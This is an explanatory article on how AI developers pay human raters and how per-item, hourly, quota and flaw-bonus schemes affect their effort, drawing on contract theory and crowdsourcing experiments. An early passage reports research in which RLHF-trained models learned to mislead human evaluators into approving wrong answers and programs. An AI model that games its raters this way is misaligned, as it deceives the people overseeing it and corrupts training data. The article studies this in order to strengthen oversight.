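# Payment and incentive schemes that reward raters for finding flaws

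## What raters are paid to do and why their effort is hard to buy

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models produce. Raters may be crowd workers who take small jobs online, contractors, or specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Much of their job is finding flaws, which are errors in an answer that the instructions ask them to report. How the company pays raters affects how hard they look for flaws and how truthfully they report them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in other jobs. The problem has a newer form now that some raters work with an AI critic, a model that writes critiques (claims that an answer contains a particular flaw) for them to use. A pay scheme can then reward raters for checking those critiques or for simply agreeing with them.

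### The work

In a comparison task, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In a scoring task, the rater grades a single answer, sometimes with only a yes or no. In a critique task, the rater writes down what is wrong and where. *É possível ganhar dinheiro ajudando a treinar sistemas de IA?* (2026), a guide to the job from the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes all of these, with people comparing pairs of answers, checking facts, looking for errors in reasoning and explaining why an answer needs work.

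The time per item varies widely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique of code.

Pay varies too. The student in Exame's article earned $20 to $30 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits raters for AI developers, offers generalists $50 an hour to look for errors in AI search output and puts its average pay at $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Mercor's rates are high for the trade. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor's own compilation of data from salary sites gives an average of $31 an hour, with $12 to $25 for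 simple tasks.

### Why a missed flaw matters

Many of these judgements are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects raters' judgements of a set of answers, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjusts the original model until its answers score well with the reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the judgements come from paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowd workers or contractors, rather than from people in ideal laboratory conditions.

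The procedure optimises for raters' approval. If raters regularly overlook some kind of flaw, the reward model learns not to penalise it, so training does nothing to discourage it. Training may even make the flaw more common, if answers with it look better than answers without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent wrong answers that raters prefer among the common sources of error in preference data.

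Wen and colleagues found this effect in two small models after ordinary RLHF training, which they had not designed to make the models misleading. They first watched people evaluate programs. On average, an evaluator wrote 2.4 simple tests per program, without large or complicated inputs. As a stand-in for human approval, they then rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, ten students with programming experience approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than before, though the programs were barely more correct. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On questions about long passages, where the reward came from a model of human judgements, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

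The evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement of a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, they earned from $1 for a confident wrong judgement to $9 for a confident correct one. With money at stake, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain what they missed. The models were small, and in the programming experiment the training reward only imitated raters, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either fact. Missed flaws also reach real training data. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used a critic model to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

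### Four outcomes of a review

A rater reviews an answer that either has a flaw or is sound, and reports either a flaw or nothing.

| | Rater reports a flaw | Rater reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer has a flaw | Flaw caught | Flaw missed |
| Answer is sound | False report | Sound answer passed |

The catch rate is the share of real flaws that a rater reports. A false report is a report of something that is not an error, or that the instructions do not count as one. An answer can also produce a false report and a miss together, when the rater complains about a harmless line and overlooks the broken one beneath it. (Terms differ between papers. A "false positive" in the work of Wen and colleagues is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted, which is a miss in the table above.)

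In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed data analyses that an AI had written. Most of them missed that the AI had ignored seasonality when it analysed peak sales, a point that someone in marketing might well raise. Some of their objections came from misunderstanding the AI's technical explanation. In several cases, a participant found no issues and said the response was satisfactory.

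A rater may miss a flaw because they didn't look, or because they looked and couldn't see it. Pay can plausibly change how long someone looks, but it is much less likely to supply missing knowledge, at least within a single task. The two causes also overlap, since a rater who wrongly believes the job is done will stop early in good faith. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are short statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers judged the assertions poorly and were overconfident, and adding plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit. A payer who sees a low catch rate therefore can't infer that the raters are lazy.

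### Moral hazard and the silent verdict

Even so, a payer would like to know that the raters are at least looking. When the payer cannot see a worker's effort, the worker may do less than the payer paid for, a problem economists call moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. An agent (the rater) chooses among actions that take different amounts of effort, and each action leads to various outcomes with various probabilities. The principal (the payer) benefits from the outcome but cannot see the action, so a contract can tie payments only to outcomes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to comparison tasks and treats a careless label as a coin flip.

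Many employers can't watch their workers all the time, but they can judge effort by results. A shop owner, for example, can count a salesperson's sales. A reviewer's effort is harder to judge this way because reviewers most often report that there was nothing to find.

A reported flaw can be checked because the rater has said what is wrong and where. Another person can run that line of code and see whether it fails. A rater can submit "no flaw found" after an hour of careful reading or after none, and the payer can't tell which from the report. To find out whether the verdict was right, the payer has to have someone review the whole answer again, at roughly the original price, and the second reviewer may miss a flaw too.

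### A batch of 100 answers

Suppose a payer has 100 AI-written code answers, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. The rater's time is worth $30 an hour. The rater can skim an answer in one minute, which costs $0.50 and catches 20% of flaws, or check it properly in six minutes, which costs $3 and catches 70%. Assume for now that the rater never makes a false report.

The wage is close to the $31 average in Mercor's compilation. One flawed answer in ten is plausible for code. *Between the Commits* (2026) studied a codebase written entirely by AI systems and counted 90.5% of Codex's proposed code fixes and 79.4% of Claude's as accurate. Proposals that were never adopted counted against the models, so their real error rates were lower. The two catch rates are assumptions, and real ones will depend on the rater and the code.

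On average, the two ways of working give these results:

| | Skim all 100 | Check all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's time | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours |
| Cost of that time | $50 | $300 |
| Flaws caught | 2 | 7 |
| Flaws missed | 8 | 3 |
| Answers passed as sound | 98 | 93 |
| Flawed share of the passed answers | 8.2% | 3.2% |

Without any review, 10% of the answers would be flawed. Among answers that pass review, 8.2% are flawed if the rater skims and 3.2% if the rater checks, so a "no flaw found" from a skimming rater is very weak evidence that the answer has no flaw.

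Skimming is sometimes the better purchase. A skim costs $25 per flaw caught and a check about $43, but the more relevant figure is the price of each additional flaw. A check catches five more flaws than a skim for $250 more, or $50 each. A payer who would give less than $50 to catch one more flaw should choose the skim. For code that will go into a product, or into the training data of a model that will repeat the mistake, $50 seems a low price, and the payer would want the check.

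Suppose the payer offers $3 per answer, the full cost of checking. A rater who checks each answer earns exactly what the time is worth. A rater who skims spends one minute per answer, worth 50 cents, and so earns $2.50 more than the time is worth. The payer receives 100 verdicts either way.

The payer can usually learn little from a single verdict about whether the rater checked the answer or only skimmed it. The chance that the rater reports nothing is 98% after a skim and 93% after a check. If the payer starts out thinking that skimming and checking are equally likely, a verdict with no flaw reported lowers the probability of a check from 50% to about 49%. A genuine flaw report is good evidence of effort and raises that probability to about 78%, but such reports follow only 7% of checks and 2% of skims.

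The whole batch is more informative, but only if the payer knows how many flaws it contains. If there are exactly ten, and each is caught or missed independently, a skimming rater would report five or more only about 3% of the time, and a checking rater would report fewer than five about 5% of the time. A simple cut-off would then separate them quite well. But the payer generally doesn't know the number, and hired the rater in large part to find it out. Two reports in 100 answers is about what one would expect from either a skim of a batch with ten flaws or a careful check of a batch with three.

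### What the payer can and cannot buy

In contract theory, a payer can get an agent to choose an action by paying for outcomes if, and only if, no other action or random mixture of actions gives every outcome the same probability with less effort. Dütting and colleagues attribute this condition to Hermalin and Katz (1991). If an easier alternative exists, any payment based on outcomes will be the same on average for both, so the agent will prefer the easier one however large the payments are.

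If a payer sees only that a verdict has arrived, no price per verdict will get the rater to check the answer, because skimming also produces a verdict and takes less effort. Paying for reports of flaws without verifying them fails in the same way. A rater could read nothing and flag each answer with a probability of 7%. For every 100 answers, the payer would then see about 7 reports, just as with a careful rater, but the rater would have spent almost no time.

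If the reports are verified, all seven of the careful rater's would hold up. Seven random flags would land on a flawed answer 0.7 times on average, and the rater would still have to name the right flaw. Once the payer can tell a confirmed flaw, meaning a report that a later check has found to be real, from a false report, skimming and guessing no longer pass for careful checking, and the payer can in principle pay raters to check carefully.

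The remaining difficulty is that most of the effort goes into checking sound answers. Checking the batch costs $300, of which $270 is spent on the 90 sound answers. Raters have to read them because nobody knows in advance which answers are sound, but this reading produces no report that anyone could confirm. Any payment for confirmed flaws therefore has to cover the cost of this reading too, even though raters find only a handful of flaws and the number depends partly on luck.

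### The parts of a pay scheme

Most schemes use more than one kind of payment or penalty. Base pay is what the rater gets for doing the work, by the item, by the hour or for meeting a quota. A flaw bonus is extra pay for each confirmed flaw, or for reaching a set number of them. An accuracy bonus is extra pay for judgements that match a known answer, whether or not a flaw was present. Penalties deduct money for missed flaws or false reports. All of these except base pay need a check, such as a second reviewer, a gold question (an item whose correct judgement the payer already knows) or a planted flaw (one the payer put into an item to see whether the rater catches it). Where nobody knows the right answer, the payer can use peer prediction, which bases a rater's pay on how their reports relate to those of other raters.

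Contractors also face cruder arrangements. World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺* describes projects that pay only after a manager approves the work, and a biologist whose managers rejected hers without giving a reason. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor's client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for any task that ran over. In the example above, a one-minute limit of that kind would make the check impossible for even a conscientious rater.

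Research practice is almost as unsettled. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on crowd workers who made decisions with AI assistance. Of the 88 that described the components of workers' pay, 47 combined base pay with a bonus. A few added penalties. One study paid five cents for a correct prediction and deducted two for a wrong one. The researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

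## Base pay by the item, by the hour or by quota

Base pay doesn't depend on checking the verdict, so it can't reward a rater for catching a flaw. But it does determine whether the rater or the payer bears the cost of the time spent looking for one.

### The cost of another minute

The rater in the running example values an hour at $30, or 50 cents a minute, and can skim an answer in one minute or check it in six. Under per-item pay, the rater's gain on an answer is:

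gain = price per answer − $0.50 × minutes spent

The price stays the same however long the rater takes, so every extra minute costs the rater 50 cents. Changing the price makes the job more or less attractive overall, but skimming always earns six times as much per hour as checking. At $3 per answer, a rater who skims makes $180 an hour and a rater who checks makes $30. At 50 cents per answer, they make $30 and $5.

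Hourly pay gives a different formula:

gain = (pay per minute − $0.50) × minutes spent

If a rater's time is worth $30 an hour, a wage of $30 an hour leaves them with no net gain, whether they skim, check or dawdle. At $36 an hour, they gain 10 cents for every minute they work, so they do best by being slow. They needn't spend the extra minutes reading. Concentrating on someone else's code is tiring, and a rater who earns the same either way has some reason to let their attention drift.

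The table shows the rater's gain on one answer.

| Base pay | Skims for 1 minute | Checks for 6 minutes | Checks for 6 minutes, idles for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per answer | $2.50 | $0 | −$2.00 |
| $30 an hour | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $36 an hour | $0.10 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| $30 an hour, with at most 6 paid minutes per answer | $0 | $0 | −$2.00 |

The cap in the last row discourages idling without reducing pay for a rater who checks an answer in six minutes. But it works only if the payer knows how long a proper check takes, which varies from answer to answer. A careful rater would lose $1.50 on an answer that needs nine minutes, and the long, complicated answers may well have the most flaws.

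Some payers who pay by the item set a minimum time per item. If a rater can't submit a verdict for six minutes, skimming doesn't earn the money any faster. But a rater working at home can still skim for one minute and do something else for five.

Under a quota, the rater is paid only after rating a set number of answers, for example $30 after ten. If the rater can leave once they finish, this is per-item pay in bundles of ten, and a rater who skims can earn the $30 in ten minutes. If the rater has to stay for the full hour, it is closer to hourly pay with a required speed, and the rater gains nothing by hurrying unless they fall behind. A rater with eight answers done and two minutes left has a strong reason to skim the last two, because the whole $30 depends on finishing them.

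### How workers respond

These formulas assume a rater who keeps track of time and cares only about money. *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) found that this is only partly true of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers responded to how much a task paid but not to how long it took. Some seemed to work towards a target, such as a round sum for the day. Such workers may not notice, or mind, that careful work pays less per hour.

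*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment on the same platform, which suggests that the form of base pay still matters. Workers looked for planets in graphs of stars' brightness, where a planet passing in front of its star leaves a small dip. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained artificial dips in known places and the rest, as far as anyone knew, contained none. The task was unusually close to looking for flaws, since workers could miss a dip or mark a harmless fluctuation, and most graphs apparently had no dip to find.

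The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per graph, per minute or per mark. Pay never depended on accuracy. Hourly earnings had been very unequal in a pilot, so the researchers adjusted the rates to bring earnings closer together.

| Base pay | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Dips found | Marks that were correct | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 45.4% | 66.0% | $5.58 |
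| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 49.7% | 71.3% | $4.80 |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 48.5% | 63.5% | $4.80 |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph. They were idle for more of the time (15% against 10%), but idling accounts for only a small part of the difference. They also found more dips and made fewer false marks.

The improvement in the catch rate was small, though. At these rates, a graph cost the payer about 4.6 cents under per-minute pay and 3.3 cents under per-graph pay, so the payer spent about 40% more to find four more dips in every hundred. Extra time doesn't help much when a worker doesn't know how to recognise a dip. But workers on per-graph pay found significantly fewer of the faintest dips than workers on per-mark pay. A payer who mainly worries about subtle flaws should probably give that result more weight than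 the overall average.

Pay per mark is a bonus for each flaw reported, with no check that the flaw is real. It produced about 40% more marks than the other two schemes, and a smaller share of them were correct. Even so, workers drew fewer than two boxes per graph, though the software allowed eight. Many of those who stopped early said they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Part of their worry was that the payer would reject it, but some seemed to care about quality for its own sake.

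The researchers also guarded against the obvious abuse of each scheme. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, and the session ended after three minutes without activity. The results therefore describe base pay with light safeguards, which is how most payers would use it.

### Paying for the part that can be counted

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the multitasking problem, a general account of why paying by the item can reduce care. If the payer can measure only some parts of a job and rewards those, the worker moves effort to them from the rest.

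A simple version of the model shows how this happens. Let *a* be the effort a rater puts into delivering verdicts, which the payer can count, and *b* the effort put into care, which the payer can't see. The payer offers α for each unit of *a*. Care earns no money, but the rater gets some satisfaction from good work, *v*(*b*), and each further unit of care adds less satisfaction than the last. Effort of either kind is tiring and costs the rater *C*(*a* + *b*). The rater then chooses *a* and *b* to make this as large as possible:

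α*a* + *v*(*b*) − *C*(*a* + *b*)

A rater who divides effort between paid work and care does best when a little more effort is worth the same in either, so that α = *v*′(*b*), where *v*′(*b*) is the satisfaction from one more unit of care. If the payer raises α, *v*′(*b*) must rise too. Because each extra unit of care brings less satisfaction than the last, this means *b* must fall. Care falls even though the payer hasn't penalized it, because the same effort now earns more in the paid work.

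Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured part of the work matters enough, a payer may do best to offer a fixed wage with no reward for the measured part, even when output is easy to count. This is the best theoretical argument for paying raters by the hour. But it relies heavily on *v*(*b*), because a rater who gets no satisfaction from careful work and has no reputation to protect won't take care under a fixed wage either.

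The evidence is mixed. In *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019) looked for the multitasking problem among about 2,700 workers on Mechanical Turk and didn't find it. Everyone got $2 for typing out fragments of an old Latin text for ten minutes, which was in effect pay for time. Some also got one cent per fragment and others five cents, regardless of accuracy.

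Workers without a piece rate typed 22.2 fragments on average. Both piece rates raised this by about 1.4 fragments, or 6%, and the error rate didn't change. To test whether workers were careful only because they expected someone to look at the results, Fest and colleagues told another 400 workers that nobody would check for typing errors and that approval was automatic. Quality didn't fall in this group either. They suggest that people take some pride in doing a decent job.

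That result is encouraging about the character of online workers, but typing is a poor model of review. Someone copying a text has to look at every letter, so working carefully and producing output mostly take the same effort, whereas a rater can give a verdict without reading the answer. Fest and colleagues also cite a field study of Chinese factory workers by Hong and colleagues (2013), which found strong support for the multitasking theory where the employer neither rewarded quality nor could observe it. A "no flaw found" verdict that nobody reviews again seems closer to the factory work than to the typing task.

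Per-item pay has also had a famous success. When the Safelite Glass Corporation switched its windscreen fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, the firm became 44% more productive and the fitters earned more, according to a study by Edward Lazear (2000) that Mao and colleagues recount. It helped that Safelite had a policy to discourage rushed, poor work and that customers can notice a badly fitted windscreen. The case for per-item pay is much stronger where a payer can trace poor reviews in a similar way.

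### Higher prices and quotas

Raising the pay per item may not fix careless work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the effect of higher pay on Mechanical Turk in 2009. The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* describes one task, in which people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The researchers assigned each person to one of three pay levels without telling them. People who were paid more did more work, but they didn't do it better.

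Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that people judge fair pay by what they are offered. Workers on the higher rate thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. The formula for per-item pay gives a simpler reason to expect the same result, since a higher price doesn't change the cost of an extra minute.

Higher pay may still change who takes the work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that low pay can bias the pool of workers by falling below many people's *reservation wage*, the least they will accept for a job. It also discusses Ho and colleagues, who found that money improved quality on tasks where more effort gives a better result, but they paid it as a bonus for good work.

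Mason and Watts also compared piece rates with quotas, under which workers were paid only after completing a bundle of work. Workers on the quota put in more effort and produced better work for less pay, plausibly because they would earn nothing for an unfinished bundle, whereas workers on a piece rate could stop at any point and keep what they had earned.

A quota of verdicts is a poor incentive for raters. A quota gets people to finish whatever it counts, so this one would give raters a strong reason to deliver each verdict but none to read the answer first. A quota of flaws would direct their effort better. However, the payer would have to confirm each flaw and estimate how many there were to find, since a rater who has to report five flaws in a batch that contains three will be tempted to invent two.

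### Spending on instructions instead

Money spent on base pay could also go toward clearer instructions for raters. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) compared the two uses in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They recruited 307 people on Prolific, a platform for research participants, to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users. One group got precise rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Another got the same rules with details missing. A third got only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help.

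Half of each group could earn an extra £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct. The "higher pay" in the paper's subtitle refers to this accuracy bonus, as base pay was the same for everyone.

Annotators with precise rules were right 85.6% of the time, against 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% across all groups, but its effect was statistically significant only among annotators with precise rules. It also made annotators 27% slower, while those with precise rules were about 15% slower than those with the general standard. Precise rules therefore improved accuracy far more than the bonus did for each extra second of work.

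Most of the gain was on entrances that had a barrier, which are the equivalent of flawed answers. Annotators recognised 60% of them with the general standard and 76% with precise rules. Some of this gain was inevitable, because the researchers had used the same rules to decide the correct labels, and nobody could guess that a missing handrail would count. Raters are in the same position, and if their instructions are vague, they will miss flaws that no form of pay would have helped them see.

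The bonus's value for money is harder to judge because the paper gives the £4.50 base pay as an hourly rate in one place and as the payment for the whole study in another. If the £4.50 was hourly, the bonus was more than eight times the base pay for an average session, which took less than five minutes. If it covered the whole study, the bonus was two-thirds of the base pay.

### What companies pay for

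Many of the rates companies now offer raters are hourly, including Mercor's. Mercor advises AI developers to pay by the hour, at least at the start of a project, and reports that many of the leading laboratories it works with have adopted hourly pay. Mercor supplies raters and charges a fixed percentage on top of what they earn, so it makes more money when they work longer at higher rates. It offers no data on quality to support its advice.

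Some of its arguments are still good. Instructions for AI projects change constantly, and each change alters how long an item takes, so the payer has to keep renegotiating the price per item. Raters on per-item pay also prefer short, easy items and skip the rest. This is a serious problem for a payer looking for flaws, because the long answers that raters skip are also the hardest to check.

Mercor concedes that hourly raters have little reason to be efficient. It suggests choosing good people, keeping them interested and looking into anyone who is unusually slow, and says companies often use time-tracking software. It also describes mixed schemes, such as an hourly wage with a bonus per item. The bonus brings back some of the pressure to rush, so Mercor suggests adding a quality requirement, which means someone has to check the work.

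Per-item pay remains reasonable for some jobs. The payer knows the cost of each verdict in advance and doesn't have to watch raters' screens. In the example of 100 answers, a payer who would spend less than $50 to catch one more flaw is better off paying raters 50 cents per answer to skim.

Mechanical Turk, the largest platform for per-item pay in research, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The experiments above are still evidence about how people respond to pay, but today's raters include many more specialists, who have other work available and may take more pride in their subject.

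### Employment status and minimum pay

Mercor advises developers to hire most annotators as independent contractors, because projects can end without much warning. In the United States, employees are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay, and contractors are not. The careful rater who makes $5 an hour at 50 cents per answer would therefore have no minimum wage protection as a contractor. *Data driven analysis of workers earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* describes how workers also spend unpaid time searching for tasks and doing work that they never submit or that the payer rejects, so real hourly earnings under per-item pay can be lower than the time spent on each item suggests.

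Contractor status also limits how a payer can supervise, because contractors are supposed to decide when and how they work. Hourly pay requires some supervision, since raters could otherwise idle and still be paid. But a company that tracks its raters' time closely and tells them how to do each review may find it harder to argue that they are independent contractors. Mercor acknowledges that the risk of misclassifying workers varies with the pay scheme.

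The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The directive sets no minimum pay, but a rater who counts as an employee would normally be covered by the country's minimum wage. Anyone paying raters by the item would then have to make sure that even the slow, careful ones earned at least that much.

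## Bonuses for confirmed flaws

Under per-item pay, a rater who spends six minutes checking an answer earns the same as one who skims it in one minute. A bonus for each confirmed flaw lets careful raters earn more, because they will collect it more often. How large the bonus has to be depends mainly on how rare flaws are.

### The smallest bonus that pays for a check

Let *f* be the share of answers that contain a flaw, *g* the gain in catch rate from checking instead of skimming, *c* the extra cost of checking to the rater, and *B* the bonus. Checking one answer raises the rater's expected bonus by *f* × *g* × *B*. A rater who cares only about money will therefore check if

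*f* × *g* × *B* > *c*

In the running example, 10% of answers have a flaw, checking raises the catch rate from 20% to 70%, and the five extra minutes cost the rater $2.50. Checking therefore raises the rater's expected bonus by 0.10 × 0.5 × *B*, which exceeds $2.50 only if the bonus *B* is more than $50.

The formula leaves out base pay per answer because the rater gets it either way. Each additional flaw found in the batch of 100 answers also cost the payer $50, because the bonus has to cover the same reading time.

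Seven confirmed flaws at $50 each come to $350, for work that costs the rater $300. The payer spends more than the work costs because the bonus also covers two flaws that a skim would have caught. If the payer adds the bonus to the existing $3 per answer, the batch costs $650, so anyone who introduces a flaw bonus should consider cutting base pay.

Cutting it to zero would be harsh, though. Even if the batch contains exactly ten flaws, a careful rater will find five or fewer about 15% of the time, and will then earn at most $250 for ten hours' work. If the batch contains only three, the rater can't earn more than $150.

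The table shows how the smallest bonus changes when flaws are rarer, harder to find or slower to check for.

| Share of answers with a flaw | Running example | Checking adds only 20 points to the catch rate | Checking takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $25 | $62.50 | $55 |
| 10% | $50 | $125 | $110 |
| 5% | $100 | $250 | $220 |
| 1% | $500 | $1,250 | $1,100 |

A bonus that works for one model may be far too small for a better one. If flaws become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger, even if each flaw is as easy to find as before.

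Raters also act on what they believe *f* to be, and a rater who has read thirty sound answers in a row may conclude there is nothing to find. The payer can announce *f*, if it is known, or raise it by planting flaws. Similarly, if raters expect the payer to confirm only 80% of the real flaws they report, the bonus has to rise from $50 to $62.50.

Much smaller bonuses may be enough under hourly pay. Suppose the payer offers $30 an hour for at most six minutes per answer, and the rater needs an extra five cents a minute to concentrate rather than idle. A rater who skims for one minute and idles for five avoids only 25 cents' worth of effort, so any bonus above $5 makes the check worthwhile. The batch then costs about $335, slightly less than with the $50 bonus and no base pay, and the rater bears much less risk. This depends on the rater having nothing better to do during the paid time. For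 someone at home who can switch to other paid work, the five minutes are worth $2.50 again and the bonus must return to $50.

### Five ways to pay it

A payer can offer the same sum for every flaw, a lump sum for reaching a set number, or larger sums for more serious flaws. When several raters review the same answers, the payer can also reward only the first rater to report each flaw, or divide a fixed pool among the raters in proportion to the confirmed flaws each one found.

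| Bonus | What the rater does after the first find | What the rater does with trivial flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sum per flaw | Keeps looking while another find seems likely enough to pay for the time | Reports them all, since they pay as well as serious ones and are usually easier to find |
| Threshold | Keeps looking until the target is met, then stops | Uses them to make up the number |
| Scale by severity | Keeps looking if a serious flaw may remain | Leaves them out, or argues that they are serious |
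| First finder only | Reports it at once, before anyone else does | Hurries to claim the obvious ones |
| Shared pool | Keeps looking, though each further find adds less | Reports them to take a larger share of the pool |

At $50 per flaw, another minute of reading is worth the rater's time if it has more than a 1% chance of turning up a flaw. Likewise, if a report takes a minute to write, it is worth the rater's time to submit any suspicion with more than a 1% chance of being confirmed, and the payer bears the cost of checking the reports that turn out to be wrong. This is one reason open bounty programmes can attract large numbers of false reports.

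A threshold bonus can be cheaper than a sum per flaw. With exactly ten flaws in the batch, checking raises the rater's chance of finding at least five from about 3% to 95%, so a lump sum for finding five has to exceed $250 ÷ 0.92, or about $272, for checking to be worthwhile. With a base payment of about 41 cents per answer to cover the rest of the rater's time, the batch costs the payer $300, compared with $350 under the sum per flaw.

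The payer saves money, but raters may stop checking before they finish the batch. A rater who finds the fifth flaw after 65 answers has no reason to check the other 35, so the payer may get a careful review of only about two-thirds of the batch. A rater who has found only one flaw after 80 answers will probably give up too.

Paying by severity directs effort toward the flaws that matter most, but serious flaws are usually rare and so need large bonuses. Suppose that two of the ten flaws in the batch are dangerous and the other eight are ordinary bugs. If checking improves the catch rate equally for both kinds, bonuses of $150 for each dangerous flaw and $25 for each ordinary bug would be just enough to pay for the check. If the payer rewarded only the dangerous flaws, each bonus would have to be $250. Someone also has to decide which flaws are dangerous, and the rater earns more when a flaw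 is classified that way.

Under the first-finder rule, the payer never pays twice for the same flaw, but the bonus is worth less to each rater because the other may report first. Suppose that two raters check the same batch independently and are equally likely to report first when both find a flaw. The other rater finds the same flaw 70% of the time and reports it first in half of those cases, so each rater loses 35% of their bonuses. The smallest bonus therefore rises from $50 to about $77. Together the two raters find 9.1 flaws on average, which costs $700, the same as paying both raters $50 for every find.

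The order in which raters report flaws isn't random, because someone who skims finishes the batch sooner and can claim the obvious flaws before a careful rater reaches them. The rule may still suit a payer who wants subtle flaws found, since a careful rater can expect to be the only one to find them.

A shared pool fixes the payer's spending in advance. Suppose there are two raters, each finds the expected number of flaws, and duplicate finds are paid. If one rater checks, the other gets half the pool by checking too, or two-ninths by skimming. The difference exceeds $250 only if the pool exceeds $900. If both raters skim anyway, they still split the $900 for a total of about four reports. A pool is worse still with only one rater, because the first confirmed flaw earns all of it.

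### Proofreading for a bonus

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested threshold bonuses on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 common spelling errors that the researchers had inserted. For each typo, workers had to give the line, the misspelled word and the correction. Base pay was 50 cents.

The researchers randomly divided 1,000 workers into groups with no bonus, a $1 bonus for everyone, or a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Among workers on ordinary base pay, those offered either bonus found an average of 1.3 more typos than those with no bonus. The average cost per worker was $1.50 with the unconditional bonus but 97 cents with the performance bonus, because fewer than half the workers earned it. Each additional typo therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional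 bonus and 36 cents with the performance bonus.

Surprisingly, a bonus for everyone worked even though it didn't depend on quality. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers thought they could lose even their ordinary pay. On Mechanical Turk, a payer could reject poor work, and the worker would then lose the money and have their approval rating damaged. A worker with $1.50 at stake therefore had more to lose than one with 50 cents at stake.

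To test this, the researchers guaranteed half the workers their base pay if they found at least one typo, and put the first typo in the opening lines. The guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional bonus. It made no significant difference to workers with the performance bonus, who already had a target.

This supports the explanation but leaves part of the effect unexplained. The figures imply that even among workers with guaranteed base pay, those who got the unconditional bonus found about 1.5 more typos than those who got none. Perhaps they doubted that the guarantee covered the bonus, or felt that better pay deserved better work.

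A second experiment ruled out one version of that last idea, that workers were repaying a pleasant surprise. Workers judged whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical, and ten of the pairs contained small differences. An unexpected extra dollar did no more for accuracy than a dollar announced in advance. A $1 bonus for judging at least 80% of the pairs correctly beat both. (This was strictly an accuracy bonus, because recognising an identical pair counted as much as spotting a difference.)

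Ho and colleagues turned the fear of rejection into a formula. A worker who produces work of quality *q* expects to gain

*p* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

where *p* is base pay, *b* is the bonus, *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort, and the two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about getting paid. In the running example, suppose the rater thinks that checking an answer raises the chance of receiving the $3 base pay by ten percentage points. That is worth 30 cents, so the bonus has to cover only $2.20 of the extra cost and can fall from $50 to $44. Guaranteeing base pay, which is fairer to raters, brings it back to $50.

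### Where to put the threshold

In a further round with 585 workers, Ho and colleagues varied what workers had to do to earn the $1 bonus. Those who had to find 75% of the typos that others found caught 1.2 more typos than workers with no bonus. A 25% target gave a gain of 1.1, though the evidence for it was weaker. A 100% target produced no clear improvement, possibly because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up.

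Another group had to find five typos. Since the article had 20, five was about the same target as 25%, but workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more. The figures imply that workers with the target of five found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. The locations of the typos they found suggest they didn't stop reading earlier. Workers with the percentage target may have found more because they didn't know how many typos it required and aimed high to be safe.

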